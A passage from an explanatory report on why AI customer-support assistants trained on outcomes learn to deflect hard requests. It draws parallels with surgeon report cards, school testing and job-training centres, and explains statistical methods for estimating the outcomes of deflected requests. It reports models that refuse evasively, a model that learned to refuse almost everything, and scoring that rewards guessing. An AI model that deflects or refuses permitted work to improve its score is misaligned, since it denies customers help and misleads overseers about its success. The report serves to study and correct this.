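| Imitation first, then the final reward | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |

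A reward for precision alone favours caution, because a short or evasive reply contains few claims that could be wrong. Adding coverage to the reward raised the text-answer rate by 3.6 points and the share of replies that addressed the customer's need by 6.5 points, but also increased flagged claims. Even with precision alone, the model answered more often than before training, probably because transfers and exits had explicit scores. They scored zero unless the customer seemed to be asking for a human operator or the case met certain other conditions, such as not needing a search of the company's documents. Deflecting therefore often scored zero, which favours attempting an answer.

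The final reward gave more weight to precision, kept coverage, and added a bonus for finding the right documents and penalties for various errors. The 88.9% therefore reflects more than coverage. The largest jump, from 78.2% to 89.3%, came when the researchers replaced a general score for following the rules with penalties for specific errors and for missing what the customer wanted. Adding two small penalties for long or malformed output then made little difference.

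The final agent gave more answers, but its replies met the customer's need less often, in 71.5% of cases compared with 80.4% for the model that imitated filtered conversations. The judge also counts ignored requests for a human as errors, so the final agent may sometimes answer when it should hand over. Stoianov and colleagues don't divide the final agent's remaining 11.1% of replies into questions, transfers and exits. Even if all of them passed the customer on, that would be about a third of the filtered imitator's combined rate of 33.9%.

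The last row of the table suggests that a habit of deflecting can persist after the reward changes. When training with the final reward started from the filtered imitator, the text-answer rate rose from 60.2% to only 77.0%, about 12 points below the rate for the agent that skipped imitation. The researchers suspect that the later training only partly revised the habits the model had copied from GPT-5.5.

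#### What happened with live customers

In a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, the filtered imitator closed 82.2% of conversations without a human operator and the final agent closed 84.4%. A third model, which the researchers had rewarded partly for writing like an operator, closed only 78.6%, although it had answered 78.2% of the benchmark conversations in text, far more than the imitator had. The benchmark contains only cases that the old bot couldn't finish, so a low answer rate on it is weak evidence of how a model will handle ordinary traffic.

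The company then compared the final agent with the old bot for eight days, with more than 17,500 conversations on each side.

| Measure | Old bot | Final agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
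| Average customer rating, among those who gave one | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The fall in repeat contact matters because more customers should have come back if the agent had mainly been sending them away. But the difference shrinks from 5.2 points at 48 hours to 2.9 at five days, and none of these figures identify customers who gave up for good. Human assessors who didn't know which system they were reviewing found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's consultations and 25.9% of the old bot's. Customer ratings did not differ significantly, and only about one conversation in ten received a rating.

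These are good results for the agent as a whole, including its new document collection and tools. They don't isolate the effect of the reward or compare training with and without the outcomes of handoffs.

### Refusals that people can rate

Models learned to deflect before developers trained them on outcomes. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic describe an earlier assistant that often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. They traced this to human raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They designed their new method to produce a model that would engage with such requests and explain its objections.

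Raters in that case saw the refusals and gave them high scores, so the evasiveness came from explicit, overly generous scoring rather than a missing outcome. Either cause can produce an evasive assistant, and the assistant's behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Ratings can also penalize refusals. *RAW* cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for other replies. Pasch didn't adjust for differences between the requests, so the gap may partly reflect the kinds of request that models refuse. Still, a gap this large is evidence against the idea that deflection usually goes unpunished. If a developer trains a model on such votes as well as on outcomes, the low ratings for refusals could offset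 some of the reward that refusals get when their outcomes are missing.

Anthropic's raters compared the harmlessness of replies to harmful requests, while Arena's users mostly wanted an answer to their own question. Neither group knew what happened to anyone after the conversation.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that such tests encourage models to guess. Deflections always score zero on these tests, so developers who use the results to choose models and training methods will tend to favour models that guess.

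Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, which has the same effect as a deflection score of 0.75.

This pressure makes a finished assistant's overall deflection rate hard to interpret. Training may first reward a support assistant for guessing, and later training on customer outcomes may leave out the conversations it handed off. If the two effects roughly cancel out, its deflection rate may look normal even though missing outcomes still push it to hand over the disputes it finds hardest.

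## What happened when surgeons, schools and job programmes were judged on outcomes

In December 1990, New York State began publishing how many patients died after bypass surgery at each of its hospitals. If a surgeon declined a very sick patient who later died, the figures did not include that death. Most other states published nothing comparable, so researchers could compare New York with them to see what the reports changed. American schools and job-training centres could also raise their scores by excluding hard cases.

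### Heart surgery

A heart bypass operation routes blood around blocked arteries. New York reported each hospital's death rate for the operation, both raw and adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November. Both states' figures included only patients who had the operation.

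Adjusting for illness removes, in principle, the reason to avoid sick patients, much as a per-request baseline does for an assistant, but *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why it may fail. Doctors know things the database lacks, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. A mediocre surgeon can also look like a good one by operating on healthy patients, with whom nearly every surgeon does well. And because the figures often rest on few operations, a couple of unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, which gives surgeons a reason to avoid any risky patient even if the adjustment is right on average.

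The researchers used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the other states, for about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart attack patients. The heart attack patients matter most here because a heart attack is an emergency that usually puts the patient in a nearby hospital, so surgeons could decide how to treat these patients but had little control over who they were.

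The reports seem to have worked among bypass patients, whose death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. But among all heart attack patients, with or without surgery, the death rate rose by about 0.45 points from 33%, an estimate at the edge of statistical significance. The first comparison is like an assistant's recorded success rate, and the second is like its whole-group success rate.

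The patients who got bypass surgery had also changed. Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients had been by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients showed no such change.

The next table splits the heart attack patients into those who had been in hospital in the year before the attack (about 29%) and those who had not. It shows changes relative to other states, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's estimates.

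| Within a year of the heart attack | No hospital stay the year before | Hospital stay the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The extra bypass operations went almost entirely to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients got no more surgery and less angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the blocked artery with a balloon. Far more of them came back with heart failure. Neither change in deaths in the table is statistically significant, but if the effect of New York's reports is dated from 1993, when they included surgeons' names, deaths among sicker patients rise by a significant 0.8 points.

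Doctors gave a similar account. In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Some of the patients whom surgeons turned away may have been better off elsewhere. After the reports came out, teaching hospitals in the two states treated sicker heart attack patients than before. Spending on these patients' earlier hospital care, a measure of how sick they were, rose about 15% relative to the change at other hospitals. If teaching hospitals are better at difficult cases, some patients ended up at a more suitable hospital because of the reports. But the figures in the table include those patients, and the sicker group still did worse overall.

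The study covers at most the first four years of reporting, and it assumes that without the reports, New York and Pennsylvania would have followed the trend in other states. Dranove and colleagues partly tested that assumption by comparing the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. In this comparison, heart failure among sicker patients still rose by about 1.5 points, but the rise in hospital costs was no longer statistically significant.

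California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so declining to operate did not remove a patient from the count. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of patient selection in those states. This is only weak evidence that reporting by illness prevents selection, because the reports relied on routine hospital records and doctors may have paid them little attention.

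### Patients who crossed the state line

New York's official risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) suspected that some high-risk patients were leaving the state for surgery and looked for them at the Cleveland Clinic, a large referral hospital in Ohio.

Of the 9,442 bypass operations they reviewed there from 1989 to 1993, 482 were on patients from New York. These cases were unusually difficult. About 44% of the New York patients had already had open heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of the Ohio patients, and 5.2% of the New York patients died, compared with 2.9% of those from Ohio. The gap in deaths had not been apparent between 1980 and 1988.

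Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, counted all New Yorkers aged 65 or over who had bypass surgery, in or out of the state. The share who had it out of state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Older New Yorkers also became more likely to get a bypass after a heart attack. Deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationwide.

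Both findings can be true, because fewer New Yorkers may have left while those who did were sicker. The 482 patients came to one hospital over five years, and a change that small could easily disappear in a statewide average. The Cleveland records also don't show why the patients went there. A New York surgeon may have turned a patient down to protect his figures, or the patient's doctor may have thought Cleveland was better at repeat operations.

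The accounts of why deaths fell are harder to reconcile. Dranove and colleagues also find that deaths fell among bypass patients, but attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people. Peterson and colleagues report that New York's patients were becoming riskier, which would make the improvement more impressive. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team measured illness, since hospital spending in the previous year is a crude guide to how dangerous an operation will be. The studies also cover different periods. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* notes that Peterson's data end in 1992, the year New York began releasing individual surgeons' results.

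Some of the improvement was probably real. The Commonwealth Fund describes a later study of New York's reports, covering 1989 to 2002, which found that surgeons with poor results were more likely to leave the profession. Patients who chose a top performer greatly reduced their risk of dying, although there was no real evidence that patients used the reports to choose. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that reviews of the research find mostly positive effects on patients' outcomes, but that results vary a great deal between studies. Surgery can improve while surgeons also avoid hard cases, and both lower the published death rate.

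*Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) distinguishes between scoring hospitals and scoring surgeons. A hospital's score may improve when a surgeon passes a difficult patient to the best-suited colleague, so scoring hospitals may encourage useful handoffs. If surgeons are scored individually, both the surgeon and the colleague may avoid the patient. The phone company's assistant is in the same position as an individually scored surgeon if its training counts only what it does itself.

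### Angioplasty and the sickest patients

New York was also the first state to publish deaths after angioplasty, in the early 1990s. Death rates for that procedure vary with the patient's condition. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) gives rates of around 0.6% for planned procedures, nearly 5% for a major heart attack with a blocked artery, and over 40% in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood. Before any adjustment for illness, one patient in shock adds about as many expected deaths to a doctor's record as 67 planned cases.

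*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare patients with heart attacks in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published angioplasty outcomes, with patients in seven nearby states that did not. The table shows the share of each group that received angioplasty in 2010.

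| Patients | Reporting states | Non-reporting states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All heart attacks | 37.7% | 42.7% |
| Major heart attack (the type called ST-elevation) | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Cardiogenic shock or cardiac arrest | 41.5% | 46.7% |

Massachusetts started reporting during the period. Before it did, 40.6% of its heart attack patients had angioplasty, compared with 41.8% in the non-reporting states. Afterwards the figures were 41.1% and 45.6%, so the rate stayed roughly level in Massachusetts while it rose elsewhere. *A Closer Look at Public Reporting and Outcomes in AMI Patients* (American College of Cardiology, 2015) summarises a separate comparison of New York and Massachusetts with six neighbouring states, which also linked reporting to less angioplasty.

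Doctors may have skipped procedures to protect their figures, but Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012) gives the researchers' other explanation, that the procedures were futile or unnecessary. Overall deaths from heart attacks did not differ between states with and without public reporting, as one would expect if the skipped procedures would not have helped.

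That explanation fits patients with major heart attacks less well. Their death rate was 13.5% in the reporting states and 11.0% elsewhere, according to Medical Xpress (2012). *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*, a review, adds that patients who received angioplasty did better in reporting states, while those who did not did worse. Both differences would appear if doctors withheld the procedure from risky patients who could have benefited. Differences in illness that the records missed could also partly explain them. Some of the avoided procedures were probably useless, but it seems unlikely that all were.

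### When New York changed the count

In 2006 New York stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock in its angioplasty reports, first as a trial and then permanently from 2008. Doctors could then treat these patients without risk to their published figures. If fear of hurting those figures had been holding them back, they should have begun treating more of these patients.

Zimmet summarises work by McCabe and colleagues on patients who had both a heart attack and shock. In New York, the share who got angioplasty rose from 30.5% before the change in public reporting standards to 39.7% after it, and deaths in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study included 45,977 patients, a quarter of them in New York, and compared 2002–2005 with 2006–2012. After adjustment for differences between patients, the chance of angioplasty rose by 28% in New York and by 9%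 in four comparison states. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that the adjusted risk of death fell by 24% in New York and by 9% in those states.

However, the result depends on the comparison. Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched 1,063 New York patients in shock with 1,063 similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish such figures and made no comparable change.

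| Period | Angioplasty in New York | Angioplasty in Michigan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002–2005, shock patients counted in New York | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| 2006–2007, trial exclusion | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| 2008–2011, permanent exclusion | 40.7% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by almost ten points and Michigan's by almost seventeen. Doctors everywhere were treating shock more actively in these years, so New York's increase alone is weak evidence of the new rule's effect. Comparisons with New Jersey and California were largely similar. The policy may well have helped, as McCabe's analysis suggests, but it did not close the gap with states that had never published the figures.

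The exclusion also gave doctors a new way to keep patients out of the count. They could show that a patient met New York's fairly strict definition of shock by measuring the pressures in the heart with a thin tube, a procedure called right heart catheterization. The procedure was becoming less common among heart attack patients in general, but Bangalore's team found that doctors used it more often on patients in shock after the exclusion began. Some doctors may have wanted the measurements for treatment, but according to Zimmet, the researchers believed doctors were trying to meet the exclusion criteria.

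In 2010 the state also stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, but this seems to have had no effect. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) covered 26,379 patients who had a heart attack and cardiac arrest, 5,619 of them in New York. New York patients were 21% less likely to get angioplasty than patients in the comparison states before the exclusion and 18% less likely after it, a change that chance could easily explain. Doctors who had to decide within minutes may not have been sure that a given patient would qualify for the exclusion. It's also possible that the figures had never been the main reason doctors held back.

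In *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025) studied patients with major heart attacks and shock at 11 New York hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors treated 87% of them invasively. For the others, the reasons doctors most often recorded for not doing so were doubt about the state of the patient's brain (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other medical problems (25%).

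All of these can be good reasons, but a doctor worried about his statistics would be unlikely to record that worry in a patient's notes. Of the patients treated conservatively, 81% died in hospital, compared with 27% of those treated invasively. The gap exaggerates the benefit of invasive treatment, because the patients treated conservatively were older and more of them had suffered cardiac arrest. Adi and colleagues still think risk aversion plays some part in the decision to treat conservatively.

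### Schools

In the 1990s, several American states began to rate schools on their pupils' state test scores. The ratings excluded some pupils, including many in special education. A school could therefore raise its average either by teaching a struggling pupil better or by classifying him as disabled.

In a 2002 working paper, *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler followed individual pupils in six large Florida counties before and after the state introduced its new test, so they could separate changes in classification from changes in who attended the schools. After the test began, schools became more likely to reclassify pupils from poor families and pupils with low earlier scores as disabled. The pattern was strongest in poor schools at risk of failing the state's standard.

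Texas gave schools a more precise incentive to exempt pupils from tests. A school's rating depended on pass rates for all its pupils and for separate ethnic and low-income groups, so one group just below the required rate could lower the whole school's rating. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used this rule to work out when a school would gain most by exempting pupils in a particular group, then compared exemption rates between groups within the same school, between schools and under different versions of the rules. They found a moderate amount of strategic exemption.

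A general rise in the diagnosis of learning difficulties can't easily explain the Texas pattern, because the incentive differed between groups in the same school. Many reclassified pupils may still have been better off. Special education can bring smaller classes and extra teaching, and a school under pressure may have noticed children it had previously neglected. The reclassification figures don't show how these pupils fared afterwards. Finding out would require following both the exempted pupils and similar pupils who stayed in the tested group.

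### Job training

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, which ran from 1983 to 2000, the federal government paid local centres to train poor adults and young people for work. The centres' scores depended on how many trainees had jobs when they left the programme or soon afterwards, and on what they earned. Far more people were eligible than the centres could train, so staff could choose applicants who were likely to find work anyway, a practice economists call cream-skimming.

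James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith studied the job training system in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002). They estimated how much the training changed people's earnings by using an experiment in which centres had admitted some applicants at random and turned others away. Centres responded to the standards, but the short-term results on which the government scored them were only weakly related to the training's long-term benefit, and sometimes negatively related to it.

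A person who finds a good job after training might have found one without it. In the terms used earlier for assistants, the centres' score depended on *q*, how well people did after training, while the benefit of training was *q* minus *v*, where *v* is how well they would have done without it. Choosing people with a high *q* wastes places only if someone else would benefit more. Heckman and his co-authors concluded that cream-skimming caused only small gains or losses in efficiency, because the people most likely to do well benefited about as much as others. Selecting easy cases can therefore make a score misleading without doing much harm overall, although it can still be unfair to the people left out.

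In an earlier study of one centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found that caseworkers tended to favour the applicants least likely to find work, even though this put the centre's results at risk. The caseworkers apparently wanted to help the people who needed it most.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), by Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, examines when job training centres recorded trainees as having left the programme. The government checked whether a trainee had a job on the date she officially left, and the centre had some freedom to choose that date after her training ended. It could record a trainee's exit at once if she had a job, or keep her enrolled for up to 90 days in case she found one. Centres also had reasons to group bad results together, since an award could depend on whether they met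 a fixed target for the year.

The two economists found that centres timed trainees' exits to win awards, and that this reduced the real benefit of the training. In this programme, manipulating the timing seems to have been more clearly harmful than choosing easier entrants. A support service makes a similar choice when it decides how long a customer must stay silent before the conversation counts as closed.

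### How far the comparison carries over

Surgeons, head teachers and centre managers knew the rules and could plan around them. Surgeons could start turning down risky patients as soon as they heard that the state would publish their results. Training updates alone can make a language model deflect more, even if it does not know the scoring rule. The surveys and the catheterization results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would learn to deflect. The human studies are more useful as evidence that a score can improve while the whole group does worse.

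The size of the effect does not transfer to conversational AI either. Report cards shifted bypass surgery towards patients who were a few per cent healthier on average, and the caseworkers in Corpus Christi resisted their incentive altogether. Professional duty, the law and seeing the patient limit how far a doctor will go to protect their results. A developer can build some restraint into training, but the drift penalty did not stop Che and colleagues' small model from learning to refuse almost everything.

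Patients could also look for another doctor when a surgeon turned them down, and some of the sickest ended up at teaching hospitals or in Cleveland. But when a company gives all its customers the same model, they all face the same tendency to turn requests away, so trying again with the same assistant may not help.

On the other hand, an assistant may have less private information than a surgeon, because the service can log everything the assistant reads. It may also handle more disputes in a day than a surgeon performs operations in a career, so a few unlucky results need not dominate its score. Most usefully, a developer can give the model the same billing dispute a hundred times before a round of training and a hundred times after, and count how often it tries to help. Nobody could test surgeons this way, because the same patient could not be brought to a surgeon both before and after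 the state published the surgeon's death rate.

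## Finding out what would have happened to deflected requests

Counting handoffs before and after training shows whether a model now deflects more, but not whether this leaves customers worse off. To judge that, the developer needs both *q*, how well an attempt would have gone, and *v*, how well things turned out for the customers the model deflected. The developer can measure *v* mostly by finding results that already exist, but has to estimate *q* from other attempts.

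Suppose the phone company's assistant attempts 50 of every 100 billing disputes, settling 42, and hands the other 50 to billing agents. Its recorded success rate is 84%. The company wants to know whether the assistant should have attempted some of the 50 it handed off.

### How the deflected customers fared

The company can look for *v* in four places, and each leaves out some customers.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
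| --- | --- | --- |
| All of a customer's conversations, linked by account | Whether she tried again in a new chat and got an answer | Help from outside the company, and contact from another account |
| Repeat contacts within a fixed period | Problems that were still open when she wrote or called | Customers who gave up, and those who came back later |
| The billing agent's closing record | What the agent did, and when | Refusals and referrals, and any credit that the agent promised but the company never paid |
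| Follow-up of a random sample | The result for any kind of deflection, including for people who gave up | People who don't reply or don't remember |

Linking conversations requires a user identifier that stays the same across them. A phone company has account numbers, but the public LMSYS collection used in *RAW* has no user identifiers. Linking also prevents a company from counting one persistent customer as many independent ones. The GPT-3.5 Turbo data in the same study contain about 30,000 conversations from 10,130 users, and accounting for repeated users made the estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, more than six times as large.

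Repeat contacts are easy to count, but the result depends on how long the company keeps counting. In T-Tech's trial, the new agent's advantage over the old bot was smaller after five days than after two. A billing dispute can take a month, so the company should wait at least that long before it takes a customer's silence as a sign that the problem was solved. The agent's closing record is available sooner, but an agent who has to meet a target for closed cases may mark a dispute as resolved too early. It's safer to check whether the credit appeared on the bill.

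Only the random sample covers people who gave up. The company should choose the customers when the assistant deflects them, before anyone knows the result, and try hard to reach every one. Suppose it picks 200 and learns the result for 180 of them through phone calls and billing records. If 40 of the 180 got their problem solved, between 40 and 60 of the 200 did, so the share is between 20% and 30%. The follow-up should also ask how much time and effort the solution took, because *v* is lower if the refund took six weeks and three phone calls.

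The company has to follow up with customers whose disputes it tried to resolve in the same way as with those it deflected. If it phones the deflected customers but counts silence after an attempt as success, attempts will look better than they are.

### How an attempt would have gone

The most direct way to learn *q* is to attempt some of the requests the assistant would have deflected. The software could give each dispute the assistant decides to hand over a 5% chance of being attempted instead, and a billing agent could check the proposed credit before it takes effect. Because these disputes are chosen at random, they represent all the ones the assistant would have deflected, including kinds it has nearly stopped attempting. The estimated success rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way with 50 attempts, and about 5 with 400.

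The supervision can distort the result. If the agent corrects the date and the customer gets the right refund, the assistant gets credit for a dispute it would have got wrong. The company therefore needs to record what the assistant proposed before the agent changed it. Some requests, such as a message about crushing chest pain, should stay out of the experiment, so the results won't cover them.

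Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, propose a similar arrangement for outside auditors. An abstaining classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories but may decline to answer. If it always declines a certain kind of input, its hidden answers to those inputs could be arbitrarily bad without an auditor knowing. They suggest that auditors could require the vendor to supply a version with some agreed minimum chance of answering every input, which would let the vendor keep the model secret. Their score measures how the classifier would do if it could never abstain. The score doesn't depend on the expert who takes over, so it estimates *q* but not *v*.

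#### Drafts that nobody sends

A company can avoid the risk to customers by having the assistant draft a reply in the background while the customer goes to a billing agent. Experienced staff then judge whether the draft would have settled the dispute. The agent's solution can help them, since a draft that credits the same three months as the agent did is probably right. This method works less well when the assistant would have needed to ask a question first, because no customer is there to answer it.

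An expert's judgement of what would have happened is still a guess. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

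Shen and colleagues kept these estimates separate from real outcomes, scoring their prediction models once on the patients with known results and once on the others. Models that ranked the first group about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the second. When the researchers brought their own model closer to the experts' estimates, it generally became less accurate on the patients with known results. A company that uses background drafts should likewise keep expert verdicts separate from real results. It can also test its experts by including some real attempts whose results only the company knows.

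#### Accidental attempts

An assistant sometimes attempts a dispute that it usually hands over. This chance variation, which *RAW* uses to study refusals, can also provide results for *q* without an experiment. Labelling the refusals in that study cost about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

However, accidental attempts are rarest where the company needs them most, as they were for Llama-2-13b-chat. Near-identical requests may also differ in some hidden way that affects both the model's choice and the result. Kireyev calculates how strong such a difference would have to be to overturn his findings. For six of his 13 main estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

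Developers can remove some of this uncertainty for their own models by rerunning each conversation to measure the chance of an attempt directly.

### Weighting the attempts

Once the company knows the chance that the assistant attempts each request, called the propensity, it can weight the results as Kilbertus and colleagues do for loans. This method, *inverse-propensity weighting*, gives each result a weight of one divided by the request's propensity.

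Suppose half of the phone company's disputes have a cancellation record in the account. The table covers 200 disputes, at the same rates as before.

| Kind of dispute | Disputes | Attempted | Settled | Weight of each result | Estimate if it attempted all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a record | 100 | 90 | 81 | 1.11 | 90 settled |
| Without a record | 100 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 30 settled |
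| Total | 200 | 100 | 84 | | 120 settled |

The recorded success rate is 84%, but the estimated rate for all 200 disputes is 60% (120 settled). That estimate is shaky, because it would have been 65% if the assistant had settled one more of the ten disputes without a record.

*Doubly robust* estimation makes better use of the data by starting from a prediction for every request, including the deflected ones. It then uses the weighted attempts only to correct the prediction's errors. In the version that Choe and colleagues use, the estimate is the average over all requests of

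*m* + (*A*/*p*)(*Y* − *m*)

Here *m* is the predicted chance of success and *p* is the chance of an attempt. *A* is 1 if the assistant made an attempt and 0 if it didn't, and *Y* is the result of the attempt.

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts a 90% success rate for disputes with a record but wrongly predicts 50% for those without. Its predictions add up to 140 successes in 200 disputes. But in the ten attempts without a record, it predicted five successes and there were only three. Each of those attempts stands for ten disputes, so the correction is −20, which brings the estimate back to 120.

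The method also works when the predictions are right but the weights are wrong. If the company wrongly believes that the assistant attempts 20% of disputes without a record, weighting alone gives 105 successes, but the doubly robust estimate stays at 120 because the predictions leave no error to correct. The method is called doubly robust because either the predictions or the weights can be wrong, as long as the other is right.

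Choe and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They computed ranges that should miss it 5% of the time. With their most flexible prediction method, ranges based on predictions alone missed it 91% of the time, compared with 3% for weighting and 5% for doubly robust estimation. The doubly robust ranges were half as wide as the weighting ranges. But when the researchers used models too simple for either part of the problem, the doubly robust ranges missed the right answer in every run.

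#### When the assistant always deflects

If the assistant stops attempting any disputes without a record, weighting would require dividing by zero. Doubly robust estimation would have no attempts to check the reward model's predictions against, so it would just repeat them. A reward model that predicts 50% for those disputes gives an overall estimate of 70%, one that predicts 30% gives 60%, and the company can't tell which is right.

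Both methods require every kind of request to have some chance of being attempted, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this rarely holds for human decisions such as bail. A company can guarantee it for an assistant by having the assistant attempt a fixed share of requests chosen at random, except in categories the company leaves out of the random selection.

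The methods can also fail when attempts are rare rather than absent, if the company sorts disputes into categories that are too broad. For example, the assistant might attempt a dispute without a record only if the customer remembers the exact date. The ten disputes it attempts would then be easier than the other 90, and giving them more weight wouldn't correct for that difference. The company should estimate the chance of an attempt from everything the assistant read, not just from the category.

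### Two versions that deflect at different rates

The phone company could also randomly assign each customer to one of two versions of the assistant. Both use the same model, but one is instructed to hand over less often.

| Version | Attempts, of 100 disputes | Settled by the assistant | Recorded success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| More willing | 80 | 57 | 71% |

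The more willing version has a lower recorded success rate, but it made 30 more attempts and settled 15 more disputes. If it attempts everything the current version would, the success rate on the extra disputes is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Those are the disputes the company is unsure about, so it can compare the 50% with how customers with such disputes fare after a handoff.

Economists call the random assignment an *instrumental variable* because it changes whether an attempt happens but affects the result in no other way. Courts create one when they randomly assign defendants to strict and lenient judges. With an assistant, the two versions have to use the same model. A newer model may settle disputes that the older one would get wrong, and the comparison could not then separate greater skill from better judgement about when to try.

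Chen and colleagues prove that the same kind of calculation gives the success rate for all cases, not just the extra ones, when the extra attempts are roughly no easier or harder than the rest. That condition fails here because it implies that attempting all 100 disputes would settle only 50, but the more willing version has already settled 57 and deflected another 20. They also consider the condition too strong for many real cases.

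*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced *contraction*, a method that uses differences in leniency to test a new decision rule. Suppose the company wants to test a new rule for choosing which disputes to hand over. The company takes the 80 disputes that the more willing version attempted, all of which have a result, and removes the 30 that the new rule would hand over first. If the assistant settled 45 of the remaining 50, the new rule chooses better than the current version, which settles 42 of its 50.

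Contraction doesn't require guessing how attempts that were never made would have turned out. But it can't test a rule that attempts more than 80 disputes in 100, and it assumes the new rule would also deflect the 20 that the more willing version deflected. A company that suspects its assistant deflects too much therefore needs at least one version that deflects considerably less.

### When the data give only a range

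The company can work out the lowest and highest possible success rates for attempting every dispute without assuming anything about the deflected ones. The more willing version settled 57 of 100 disputes and deflected 20. Attempts at those 20 might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the rate is between 57% and 77%. The same calculation for the current version gives a range of 42% to 92%. Because customers were assigned to the versions at random, the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 57% to 77%.

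Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of overlap is the narrowest range the data can support without further assumptions. The current version does not narrow the range here, but combining two versions that avoid different kinds of dispute could produce a narrower range than either does alone.

The company's current assistant hands over 50 disputes and settles 42 of the other 50, so it would have settled between 15 and 35 of the deflected ones (30% to 70%) if it had attempted them. The follow-up found that 20% to 30% of these customers got their problem solved after a handoff. Even in the worst case for the assistant, attempting all 50 would have helped at least as many customers as handing them over.

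If billing agents had solved 170 of the 180 cases with known results, the range for *v* would be 85% to 95% before any deduction for the wait. The company should then keep the handoffs unless waiting does customers a lot of harm. Neither conclusion accounts for sampling error, which could move the ends of the follow-up range by several points. A company with results this close would want a larger sample before changing anything.

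Even a wide range can therefore settle a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop this idea in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* for decisions such as bail and lending, where they want a rule to be accurate for two groups of people and fair between them. For particular measures of accuracy and fairness, they show how to check whether any possible set of missing results could justify the existing rule. If none could, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing results are.

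Ranges can also be more useful than exact estimates. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment results, simulated ten loan officers and hid the results of the loans those officers would have rejected. Models trained with the ranges did better than models trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption was true. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the formula divides one estimate by another, which is hard to do reliably.

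### Warning signs

These estimates take months to produce. In the meantime, three patterns may suggest that missing outcomes are making an assistant deflect too much, though each can have an innocent explanation.

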